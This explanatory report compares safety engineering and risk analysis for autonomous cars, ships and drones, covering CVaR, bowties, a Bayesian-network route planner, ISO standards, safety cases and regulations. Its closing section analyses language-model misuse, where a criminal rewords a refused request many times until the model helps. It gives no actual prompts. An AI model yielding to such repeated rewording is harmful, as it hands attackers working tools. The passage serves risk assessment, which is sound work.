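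Different measures can also give the same result in practice. A controller often estimates CVaR by simulating possible futures and averaging the worst 5%, rounded up to a whole number of futures. With 20 or fewer futures, this leaves only one, so the CVaR estimate equals the worst simulated outcome. *RCSP* (2026), a study of robot navigation, warns that a single outlier can then determine what the robot does. A plain average has the opposite weakness, because many harmless futures can outweigh a dangerous one.

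Some assessors doubt that anyone can supply a believable probability distribution. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) describes RBAT, a risk assessment tool for autonomous ships. RBAT's developers gave up on combining probability with consequence because the probabilities were too hard to predict. Assessors using the tool instead rate how severe the worst outcome would be and how well the design's safety measures would prevent losses. These ratings may be enough to approve a design, but they give a ship at sea little basis for choosing between two routes that could both end in the same disaster.

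### Two meanings of "barrier"

A barrier in a bowtie diagram is a safeguard that can fail, such as a safety filter with its sensors and brakes, while in a control barrier function the term refers only to the edge of the safe region.

Confusing the two could make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a safety filter keeps the probability of leaving the safe region below 1% per manoeuvre. An analyst might enter 0.01 in a bowtie as the barrier's failure probability. But the 1% covers only the random disturbances in the filter's model. If the radar also misses the other vehicle in 2% of manoeuvres, the barrier could fail about 3% of the time:

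1 − 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.03

### Planning a ship's route with a Bayesian network

Gezer and colleagues designed a route planner for unmanned ships that combines an accident model with a simple risk measure. They tested it on a simulated model of a 36-metre research vessel entering the harbour of Kristiansund, Norway, through a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides.

The planner builds a tree of possible routes by picking random points in the navigable water and connecting each one to the points it has already reached, keeping the connections that score best. At up to three places along each candidate stretch, it uses a Bayesian network to estimate how likely a collision or grounding would be, and how severe, if the ship passed that place on a given heading at a given time.

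The network is shaped roughly like a bowtie. The left side contains water depth, distance to shore, the weather, and how close another vessel will come and how soon. These affect the ship's ability to recover from trouble, which acts as a preventive barrier. Collision and grounding are in the middle. The right side contains the severity of each, which rescue services can reduce. The researchers used ranked nodes to fill in the probability tables and chose the weights themselves.

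Severity has five levels, each with a weight:

| Severity | What it includes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No accident, or light contact without damage | 0 |
| Marginal | Cosmetic damage | 4 |
| Moderate | Damage to the hull, propeller or rudder, with minor injuries at most | 16 |
| Critical | A hull breach, serious injuries or a small fuel spill | 64 |
| Catastrophic | A death, the loss of the ship or a large oil spill | 256 |

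The risk index for each kind of accident is the average weight divided by the largest:

r = Σ p(severity) × weight / 256

Suppose that at some place the probabilities for grounding are 10% marginal, 5% moderate, 4% critical and 1% catastrophic. The average weight is 6.32, so the index is about 0.025. If the index for collision is 0.05, the planner combines the two as

1 − (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.074

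It rejects any stretch on which a sampled value exceeds 0.15, even if the average for the stretch is low. Among the remaining routes it looks for the cheapest. With the settings in the test, and leaving aside a penalty for turning, a stretch of ℓ metres with an average index r costs

0.1ℓ + 90rℓ

A metre travelled at an index of 0.01 therefore counts as much as 10 metres of risk-free water, and a metre at the limit of 0.15 counts as much as 136. The ship will make a long detour to avoid even water that is within the limit.

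In one simulation, the planner made three successive plans, and the route shifted as another vessel moved. The planner also stores the network's results for every place it examined, including the rejected ones. Someone on shore can therefore look up whether the risk of collision or grounding ruled out a passage, whereas a single score would not distinguish the two.

### Is it fast enough?

One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds. The ship needed a new plan every 16.7 seconds, the time it takes to sail 50 metres at 3 metres per second. That is enough time for nearly 90,000 calculations, or a tree of about 1,640 points. Doubling the number of points roughly quadruples the work, because each new point must be compared with all its neighbours. The 1,500 points the researchers chose for the test would take about 14 seconds.

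This is fast enough for a slow ship. A car's safety filter has 20 to 50 milliseconds for each step, which would allow only 100 to 260 such calculations. A car could still use a Bayesian network to update a single risk estimate, as ReSonAte does with a bowtie, but it could not search a large tree of routes at every step.

### What the ship's risk index leaves out

The index is an average, so different dangers can have the same score. A 5% chance of a catastrophe, a 20% chance of a critical accident and an 80% chance of a moderate one all give 0.05. CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes would distinguish them, with average severity weights of 256, 64 and 16. The weights already make the planner put more weight on avoiding severe accidents, since each level above marginal counts four times as much as the one below. But with these weights, the planner still treats one catastrophe and four critical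 accidents as equally bad. Gezer and colleagues suggest trying CVaR on the same distributions, which would not require changing the network.

The limit of 0.15 is also hard to interpret. Read literally, it permits a 15% chance of a catastrophe, or even a 100% chance of hull damage, which has an index of only 16/256 (0.0625). No harbour authority would accept either. Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the network against accident records, and they write that its probabilities are for comparing places and are not accident frequencies. So 0.15 is a setting that an engineer adjusts until the routes look sensible, unlike the limits on deaths per flight hour in the drone rules.

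The formula for combining collision and grounding treats them as independent, although they share causes in the network. This usually overstates the combined risk. If each has an 8% chance of a catastrophe and no other outcome, the combined index is 0.154, and the planner rejects the stretch. But if both accidents tend to follow from the same engine failure, they will often happen together, and the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 8%. For barriers with common causes of failure, assuming independence understates the risk, because an accident happens only when all the barriers fail.

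Other simplifications could hide danger. The planner checks a 150-metre stretch only every 50 metres, so a short peak in risk can fall between two checks. It assumes other vessels hold their course and speed, and it considers only the vessel that will come closest. It also ignores the international rules for preventing collisions at sea and may pass a vessel on the forbidden side. Other crews would not expect that, which adds a risk that the network does not include.

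The test covered one simulated harbour and measured computing time, not accidents. It is good evidence that a ship can use a Bayesian network while planning a route, but not that doing so would reduce accidents.

An earlier planner from the same research group gives some idea of the price of caution. Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, used a Bayesian network's probabilities of collision and grounding as part of the cost of a route. They varied the weight on distance, with 50 simulated runs for each setting:

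| Weight on distance | Average path length | Average hazard probability | Highest hazard probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 111.4 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.3 made the average path 8% longer and cut the average hazard probability by almost three quarters, but the worst run hardly improved. A limit on the peak, like the one in the later planner, addresses this directly. The first row shows exactly zero in all 50 runs. This is another sign that these figures are not real accident probabilities, because no passage among obstacles is free of risk.

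### Do control barrier functions ignore likelihood?

Gezer and colleagues justify their approach partly by arguing that control barrier functions, among other methods, do not account for how likely an event is or how bad its consequences would be. This is true of ordinary control barrier functions, but risk-aware versions do account for likelihood. In the crowd simulation by Wang and colleagues, for example, the filter's model gives each obstacle a 60% chance of going straight, a 20% chance of swerving left and a 20% chance of swerving right.

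The method in *Safety Under Uncertainty* (Black, Fainekos and colleagues, 2023) lets the engineer choose the highest acceptable probability of leaving the safe region within a set time. In the paper's first test, a simulated robot tried to reach a target outside the circle it was supposed to stay in, while random disturbances pushed it around. The paper compares the method with an older one whose guarantee depends on how near the edge of the circle the robot starts but not on how strong the disturbances are. From the starting point in the test, the older method could not guarantee a risk below 50%, however small the disturbances were.

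| Method | Guaranteed limit on the risk | Share of 100,000 runs that left the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 50.5% | 0% |
| Older, other settings | 99.0% | 0% |
| New | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| New | 50.5% | 45.8% |

A guarantee that the risk is below 99% is not useful when the robot never leaves the circle. The new limits were more informative, although the stricter one was still about 100 times the observed rate.

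Black and colleagues then simulated a car joining a motorway with ten other vehicles on it. With the risk limit at 1%, all 1,000 merges were safe, and the car always pulled in behind one particular vehicle. With the limit at 12%, 914 of 1,000 merges were safe, and in a quarter of the safe merges the car pulled in ahead of that vehicle instead. Changing the risk limit changed the car's behaviour, much as the risk index changes a ship's route.

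The guarantee depends on the largest effect that the disturbances can have. The motorway analysis uses the largest effect seen in 1,000 simulated runs, so a rarer and stronger disturbance could invalidate the guarantee.

The criticism about consequences is fairer. Black's limit treats every departure from the safe region the same, whether the car scrapes a mirror or hits a lorry head-on. A filter based on CVaR accounts for how far outside the region the vehicle might go, but that distance is a poor measure of injuries. A Bayesian network could remedy this by setting the filter's limit, so that a ship is allowed less risk near a crowded ferry than near a buoy. *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2022) had already connected the two fields in a similar way, by building a risk model based on STPA and a Bayesian network into a ship's control system.

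### Which number should the vehicle use?

Even with a good accident model, an engineer has to choose which of its outputs the vehicle should act on. *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) tests three options on an unmanned boat that follows an underwater vehicle: expected economic loss, individual risk (usually the probability that a particular person is killed) and the probability of a hazardous event. The tests included simulations and trials with a real boat on the Trondheimsfjord in Norway. The choice of metric influenced the boat's planned path.

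Suppose, for example, that the boat can pass close to either rocks or a kayaker. Near the rocks, it has a 2% chance of running aground, which would cost $50,000 in repairs. Near the kayaker, it has a 0.5% chance of a collision, which would cost $10,000, and one such collision in ten kills the kayaker.

| | Rocks | Kayaker | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hazardous event | 2% | 0.5% | Kayaker |
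| Expected repair cost | $1,000 | $50 | Kayaker |
| Individual risk to the kayaker | 0 | 0.05% | Rocks |

If the engineer also counts a death as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss near the kayaker rises to $5,050, so passing near the rocks is preferable under this metric too. The boat's sensors and accident model are the same in every case, so the choice of metric alone can determine who bears the risk. Kristensen and colleagues therefore argue that designers should consider the metric's effect on safety when they design the control system.

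*A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Utne, 2025) assesses how useful existing metrics are for autonomous systems in unstructured surroundings. According to Utne, a suitable metric must combine information about place and time, cover both immediate and long-term risk, and account for uncertainty. The control system must be able to use it, for instance to plan a path, and human supervisors also need risk information to understand the situation. Gezer and colleagues cite the review as evidence that the choice of metric is still open.

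Gezer and colleagues' own index meets most of these requirements. It depends on where the ship is and when it gets there. The planner uses both the index's peak and its total along the route, although neither covers anything beyond the current plan. The stored probabilities can help a supervisor on shore. The main gap is the treatment of uncertainty, because the network produces the same output whether the values in its tables come from many accidents or from quick guesses. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

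### What a fair test would look like

Two risk measures can be compared fairly only if everything else stays the same. *Trajectory Optimization Under Stochastic Dynamics Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2025) compares CVaR with another way of scoring unsafe outcomes, using the same method for finding routes and the same number of simulated futures for both. It then estimates the true collision rate by replaying the chosen route many times with random disturbances.

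A test that included accident models would need to try each model with each risk measure. The models would be a bowtie with fixed probabilities, a bowtie that software updates, and a Bayesian network. The measures would be expected loss, CVaR and a limit on the probability of an accident. An improvement could be attributed to the model if the Bayesian network did better with all three measures, or to the measure if CVaR did better with all three models. The test should also include an ordinary filter with a larger safety distance, because Chang and colleagues' experiment with pedestrians did not establish whether CVaR or distance had made the difference.

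A fair comparison would also require the methods to take about the same time to reach the goal, since slowing down makes almost any vehicle safer. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of obstacles from 20 to 30, their learned controller reached its goal in 88% of runs, compared with 40% for a CVaR filter with a fixed risk level. But the learned controller's successful runs took 16 seconds on average, compared with 7 for the filter's. Part of that difference may come from harder runs that only the learned controller completed. Even so, the filter might have succeeded more often if it had taken longer.

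People who did not build any of the models should choose the test's faults and hazards. Otherwise the result depends on which team's list the test uses. For example, a bowtie that includes radar failure will do well if the test has many radar failures, as will a filter tuned for wind gusts if the test has many gusts. The test should also include some hazards that no team listed, such as deep water on a road.

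Researchers would need about 1,100 runs of each method to reliably distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 4% one. They should also record the predicted risk before each run, because a method can produce good actions even when its probabilities are far too high or too low.

No published study seems to have done all this. Kristensen and colleagues varied the metric, Wang and colleagues compared controllers in one simulator, and Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's changing estimate with a fixed rate. Part of the grid would be fairly easy to fill in for ships, because Gezer and colleagues have published their code and data, and their planner can work with any Bayesian network that meets a few basic requirements.

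## Why does safety engineering practice differ from risk analysis?

A safety engineer preparing a driverless car for the road wants to know whether every known hazard has adequate safeguards, while a risk analyst wants to know how much harm to expect from all the hazards together and how certain that estimate is. The engineer therefore produces an argument that the safeguards are adequate, and the analyst produces a probability distribution of harm. Regulators of cars and ships mostly ask for the engineer's argument, and companies rarely compare risk models carefully before they release a vehicle.

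### From a hazard list to an integrity level

Safety engineers start with a list of what could go wrong and rate each entry. For cars they use ISO 26262, which covers harm from faults in electronics and software. For each dangerous malfunction in each driving situation, they choose three classes:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that could kill).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (situations that make up more than 10% of driving time).
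- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

A table in the standard converts these into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding the three digits gives the same result. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower sums, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

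A fault that stops a car from braking for a stationary vehicle in city traffic could cause a fatal crash (severity S3), and the situation is common (exposure E4). If an attentive driver could almost always brake instead (controllability C1), the class numbers add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. In a robotaxi nobody can step in, so controllability is C3 and the level rises to ASIL D.

When a car has a driver, engineers can often avoid having to make complicated software meet the strict safety levels. In the lane-keeping example from Werling and colleagues, only the cap on steering force, which works without a camera, has to meet ASIL D. Gentle drifts that the driver can correct are usually rated QM. Without a driver, the perception software itself has to meet the strict requirements.

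Under ISO 26262, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) determines how rigorously engineers must review, analyse and test their work. ASIL D also includes a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. The standard sets no target failure rate for software, which avoids the dispute over whether software can have a failure rate.

Adding up classes is easier to defend here than in the drone procedure that Denney, Pai and Johnson criticised. One step in exposure or controllability stands for roughly a factor of ten, so the sum behaves like a rough logarithm of risk. Severity has no such scale, and S3 covers both a crash that kills one person and one that kills forty.

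The rating also depends on how finely engineers divide up the situations. "City driving" is E4, but "city driving at dusk behind a bus" might be E2, which lowers the ASIL by two levels. ISO 26262 forbids choosing a level of detail that inappropriately lowers the rating, but it does not require engineers to add up the risk across the narrower situations.

### Harm without a fault

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers dangerous behaviour by perception and decision software when nothing has broken, as on the flooded road in San Antonio. Engineers look for scenarios that the system cannot handle, improve the system or restrict where it may drive, then look again. They continue after release, using reports from the road. They aim to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios, both known and undiscovered.

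ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning. For a learned component, much of the safety work concerns the training data and development tools rather than the code. An engineer might have to show, for example, that the training images include enough pedestrians at dusk.

Werling and colleagues use all three standards but argue that they leave out a step, so an engineer could follow them all and still not know how many pedestrians a car's camera may miss. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to fix every error they find. They can fix a wrong line of code, but a perception network will always miss some pedestrians. For self-driving cars, ISO 21448 suggests setting a numerical risk limit for the whole vehicle and breaking it down into requirements for components, but it is vague about how to do this and only mentions the statistical methods needed. ISO/PAS 8800 is written for engineers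 who have already done the breakdown under the other two standards.

Some invented figures show why the missing step is hard. Suppose a company allows one serious injury to a pedestrian per 10 million hours. The car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 10 hours, and one failure in ten causes a serious injury. Braking may then fail in 1 encounter in 100,000. What this means for a sensor depends on the design:

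| Design | How often each sensor may miss a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three independent sensors, two of which must detect the pedestrian | 1 in 550 |
| The same three, but some condition blinds all of them once in 200,000 encounters | 1 in 775 |

Nobody can write the sensor's requirement without knowing the rest of the system and its common causes of failure. BMW fills this gap with its component measurements and simulations. The arithmetic supports its engineers' claim that the standards are incomplete, though they have an interest in making that claim because they are offering a supplement.

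### Safety cases, and an audit of one

Engineers bring this work together in a safety case. They start with a main claim, such as "this truck poses no unreasonable risk on its approved routes", and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* distinguishes product evidence, such as specifications and test results, from process evidence, which shows that staff produced those results systematically, with enough rigour and independent review. A safety case may include probabilities, but it does not have to.

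Aurora, which develops driverless freight trucks in the United States, hired the engineering firm Edge Case to audit its safety case. Edge Case (2026) announced the result in June 2026, after a three-month audit. The auditors reviewed the structure of the whole argument and checked a sample of claims that they selected themselves. They compared the safety case with ISO 26262, UL 4600 (a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products) and safety elements published by the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

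Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. According to the announcement, Urmson does not select projects or influence reports, and Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* also disclosed the connection. Even so, an auditor that Aurora chose and whose board includes Aurora's chief executive is much less independent than a regulator.

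Sampling also limits what the audit could find. If 5% of the claims were badly supported, a random sample of 50 would miss them all only 8% of the time. But if one claim out of 500 were wrong, the same sample would miss it 90% of the time. One wrong claim can be enough to cause an accident, for example a claim that two braking systems fail independently. The announcement gives no sample size, list of weaknesses or estimated crash rate. The audit is fairly good evidence that Aurora keeps its safety case in order, but weak evidence about how often its trucks will crash.

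*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) calls systematic methods for judging safety cases underdeveloped, although companies have put considerable effort into writing the cases. *Assessing a Safety Case* proposes scoring the support for each claim separately from the status of its evidence. A well-argued claim with unfinished tests would then score high on support and low on evidence status.

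### What risk analysts ask for

A risk analyst reading a safety case would look for the total risk. The case might list 200 hazards, each of which engineers expect to injure someone seriously once in 100 million hours. Each hazard looks negligible, but together they would cause a serious injury every 500,000 hours on average. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day would reach that in five days.

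The analyst would also want to know how uncertain the total is. Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn define risk as how uncertain and how severe an activity's consequences are for something people value. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that an analyst who cannot justify a single probability can give a range. A range of 25% to 50% means the event is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than one head in one toss.

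Aven's approach also requires analysts to state how strong the knowledge behind a number is. In a scheme he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are scarce or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. BMW's illustrative figure of 1.1 braking failures per 100,000 encounters came from 1,000 encounters and an assumption that the sensors fail independently. The knowledge behind it is weak until someone has looked for shared causes of failure. The same figure from several million recorded encounters would rest on much stronger knowledge, and a company would have more reason to act on it.

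An assessment can be rated "weak" even if the analyst did good work. Wilson and colleagues note that a sound assessment with few data can be better than one with more data but hidden assumptions. However, analysts often leave out the uncertainty. In the studies of fairness in hiring software that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

In 1996, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, described six levels of treating uncertainty. An analyst can identify the hazard, assume the worst case, give a plausible upper bound, give a best estimate, draw a risk curve, or draw a family of curves like those of Kaplan and Garrick. Much of safety engineering happens at the first few levels, often for good reason. If a $5 cover removes a hazard, an engineer can decide to fit it without drawing a family of curves. The higher levels are worthwhile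 when the safeguard is expensive or the choice is close.

Paté-Cornell and other decision analysts also want the attitude to rare, large losses stated separately from the risk estimate. Suppose one fleet has ten crashes a year, each killing one person, and another has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that kills 1,000. Both average ten deaths a year, and every one of these crashes would be S3 under ISO 26262. Whether the two fleets are equally acceptable is a question of values. A Dutch guideline for plants with hazardous substances makes this judgment explicit by requiring accidents with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times as rare: one that kills at least 10 people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 at most once in 10 million years.

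Engineers often express caution by choosing pessimistic inputs, which distorts comparisons between hazards. If they triple every failure probability, an accident that requires two failures looks 9 times too likely and one that requires four looks 81 times too likely. Money may then go to preventing the four-failure accident even when the two-failure accident is more likely.

### Harm per use and harm in total

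A risk figure means little without its unit of exposure. One harm per million uses sounds tiny, but the total depends on how many uses there are:

| Uses | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

The same applies to cars. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet the size of Waymo's in early 2026, which drove about 200 million miles a year, would have about two fatal crashes a year. If every vehicle in the United States had that rate, there would be about 33,000. This would not necessarily count against the technology, because those miles would replace human driving, which also causes deaths. But a hazard that never occurs in a pilot project can occur weekly in a national fleet, so safeguards that were adequate for the pilot may not be enough for the larger fleet.

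The choice between hours and miles matters too. A rate of one injury per million hours equals one per 15 million miles in a traffic jam moving at 15 miles an hour, and one per 60 million miles on a motorway at 60. A company that reports only the more favourable unit can make the same car look four times as safe.

A percentage can be ambiguous. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a 40% chance of rain, which is unclear until the forecaster says what event it refers to. A "1% chance of failure" for a car is likewise unclear until the analyst specifies whether it is per pedestrian, per trip or per year.

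### The best case for each side

Analysts can fairly reply that engineers still make judgments about probability when they avoid numbers. An engineer who chooses E3 over E4 has estimated how often a situation occurs, and anyone who calls a hazard "acceptable" has compared it with something. Without a common scale, nobody can tell whether the next million dollars should go to better radar or to lens washers, or whether 200 hazards that were each judged acceptable make the car as a whole too dangerous.

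Engineers argue that a poorly supported estimate can make a necessary safeguard seem unnecessary. An analyst might estimate that the driving network misses 1 pedestrian in 10 million and conclude that a separate emergency braking system is not worth its cost. If the true rate in heavy rain is 1 in 1,000, the car will lack the one system that would have prevented the collisions. Insisting on independent braking regardless of the estimate would save lives in that case, though it would waste some money if the estimate were right.

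A total can also omit harms that nobody counted. *Green Lights And Red Flags* (Mondaq, 2026) reported that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, for instance by blocking ambulances and firefighters. A crash rate does not include a patient who reaches hospital late. If a hazard list included "blocks an ambulance", somebody would at least be responsible for preventing it.

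The engineers' argument is strongest when the knowledge behind a risk estimate is weak, which suggests a compromise. A company can use even rough estimates to decide where to add safeguards, because a mistake there is seldom dangerous. It should rely on an estimate to remove a safeguard only if the knowledge behind it is strong. The analysts' point about totals holds in either case, since an engineer can add up the hazards without removing any safeguards.

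### How safe is safe enough?

The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of "unreasonable risk", but both leave open how much risk is acceptable. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of safety researchers, quotes both definitions and raises the question of who should decide what is acceptable: the public, experts, politicians or the people who use the system.

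There are three common ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. In British practice, a company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding every safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. A regulator can instead compare an autonomous vehicle's risk with that of a human driver, or set a fixed limit.

Safety engineering practice and risk analysis can give different answers for the same car. Suppose a car has one fatal crash per 200 million miles, less than half the rate of American drivers, but its maker has left out a $20 lens washer that would prevent a tenth of those crashes. Over the car's lifetime of 200,000 miles, the washer would prevent 0.0001 fatal crashes, which is worth $1,000 at $10 million per life.

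| Criterion | Is the car safe enough? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | No, until it has the washer | Somebody must price a life and judge what is out of proportion |
| No worse than the average human driver | Yes | The average includes drunk and distracted drivers |
| At most one fatal crash per billion miles | No, its rate is five times too high | Showing compliance takes 3 billion miles without a fatal crash |

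Only the first criterion requires the maker of a good car to keep improving it when improvement is cheap. It would not require a $50,000 sensor with the same benefit as the washer. The comparison with human drivers is the easiest to explain, but the total can improve while the risk to some people increases. If injuries to car occupants fell from 80 to 40 while injuries to cyclists rose from 20 to 30, the total would fall by 30% even though cycling had become more dangerous. A fixed limit is clear and lets engineers work backward to component requirements, as in the drone rules, but it needs the most evidence.

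Matching human drivers may not satisfy the public either. Workshop participants observed that people often expect more of autonomous systems than of human-operated ones.

### What regulators now require

The drone procedure described earlier is unusual because it derives its requirements from numerical accident targets. The main recent rules and proposals for cars, trucks and ships do not require a calculated accident probability, and the EU AI Act mentions probability but gives no method for calculating it.

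| Rule | Status | Standard of safety | Does it demand a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since July 2026 | That of a conventional ship | No |
| British principles for automated vehicles | Draft, June 2026 | A careful and competent human driver | No, the government rejected a numerical target |
| US bill on self-driving vehicles | Introduced February 2026 | No unreasonable risk | No |
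| US bill on driverless trucks | Through a House committee, May 2026 | At least as safe as a human-driven truck | Not explicitly |
| EU AI Act | Law | Acceptable remaining risk | In its definition of risk, but with no method |

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the UN's International Maritime Organization, calls for a risk assessment but leaves the choice of method open. It lists STPA, IEC 61508 and the RBAT tool among its references, and the owner and the national authority agree on the form of the results. The safeguards should be mainly independent layers, with the number of layers proportional to the risk. They should account for single failures and for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. This approach is close to a bowtie analysis that considers common causes of failure.

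The code also covers changes after approval. For example, if an onshore control centre that supervises one ship takes on another, the authority may require a review of the original assumptions. The code's weak point is its benchmark, because it gives no accident rate for a "conventional ship" and defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 2032 as the expected date for a binding version, after a period of collecting experience.

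The British government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. They describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather and giving way to emergency services. The standard is that of a "careful and competent" human driver, which the government considers higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. One principle is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users, such as cyclists.

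The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, crash rates vary by type of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision statistics also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

These are good reasons not to demand a crash rate before release, and they are consistent with the calculations about test mileage. They are weaker reasons for having no target later, because the government must report every year on how the authorised vehicles perform. A driving test can show that a car passes a cyclist correctly, but not whether it fails to do so once in 1,000 times or once in a million. ITS UK, a transport industry body, supports the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on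 Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for objective metrics and clear definitions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would require manufacturers to write a safety case before selling a self-driving vehicle. The safety case would have to contain claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, along with the hazard analyses and the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria. One manufacturer could therefore compare its vehicles with average drivers and another with sober drivers. Manufacturers would give the safety case to the government on request but would not need approval. According to the National Law Review, the bill was still in a House committee in May 2026, after a 12–11 subcommittee vote.

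In testimony on a draft, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could deploy vehicles without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". Past experience supports this concern. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the safety reports that developers had been sending to NHTSA voluntarily. NHTSA did not evaluate them, and many lacked meaningful safety information, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. A compulsory safety case would contain more, but a company has less reason to make it convincing if nobody will examine it.

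The truck bill has a more definite benchmark. Manufacturers would have to certify, with a safety case, that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The bill does not require a probability, but a company would struggle to support that claim without comparing crash rates. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the detailed standard. Meanwhile, in June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate self-driving vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

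The EU's AI Act defines risk by how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The Act leaves most requirements for cars, aircraft and ships' equipment to the laws for those products, but the definition applies to AI used in areas such as hiring and justice. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating this risk in the preparatory documents or in later guidance. The harms include violations of fundamental rights, which are hard to measure on the same scale as injuries.

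The lack of a method matters because companies assess some of the risks themselves. A provider whose system falls into a listed high-risk area can avoid the stricter rules by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a measurement method that puts their system in a lower risk class. A company could easily do this by changing the unit of exposure. If a system harms 1% of its users each year, and each person uses it 1,000 times a year, the provider could report a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per use.

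## Do the methods carry over to general-purpose AI?

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that companies building highly capable AI could use, and graded ten of them. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts. They "recommended" bowties and only "encouraged" STPA. They doubted that fault trees and event trees alone would reveal much, because an AI catastrophe would also involve economic and political events. They warned that all ten techniques together would not be enough, and that companies should also test their models for dangerous capabilities.

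AI companies have since relied mainly on such tests. Their safety frameworks typically set a capability threshold, such as the ability to help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and require extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Such a test can identify a hazard, but it doesn't measure the risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Several groups have therefore gone back to probabilistic risk analysis to estimate those quantities.

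### Why a language model is harder to analyse than a car

A general-purpose model can write text and code, answer questions and operate other software. Drawing a bowtie for its misuse is easy:

criminal asks for help with an attack → model refuses → criminal has a working attack tool → victim's defences → ransom and lost business

Putting numbers on it is harder, partly because criminals adapt. Suppose the model wrongly helps with 1 harmful request in 100. If a car's sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 100, the miss rate is 1%, because pedestrians do not come back to try again. A criminal can reword a request 200 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

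1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the company closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 10%, but the criminal can open another account or switch to a different model. The probability that the barrier fails therefore depends on how determined the criminal is, and a test on a fixed set of requests cannot measure that.

A general-purpose model also has no fixed operating domain. A car company can decide that its cars won't drive in snow, but the developer of a language model may not know whether a customer will use it to summarise letters or to run a payment system. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits proposed that assessors examine a whole system in a particular use and define an operating domain for that use. Jackson and colleagues, who reported in September 2026 on a workshop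 of 22 experts, also prefer to assess the system, including the tools and interfaces around the model.

STPA works well for intended uses. If a shop lets a model issue refunds, an engineer can list the commands the model may give, cap the refund amount and apply STPA to each command. It works less well for misuse, because a criminal chooses the tools and the target, and the developer may never learn what they were.

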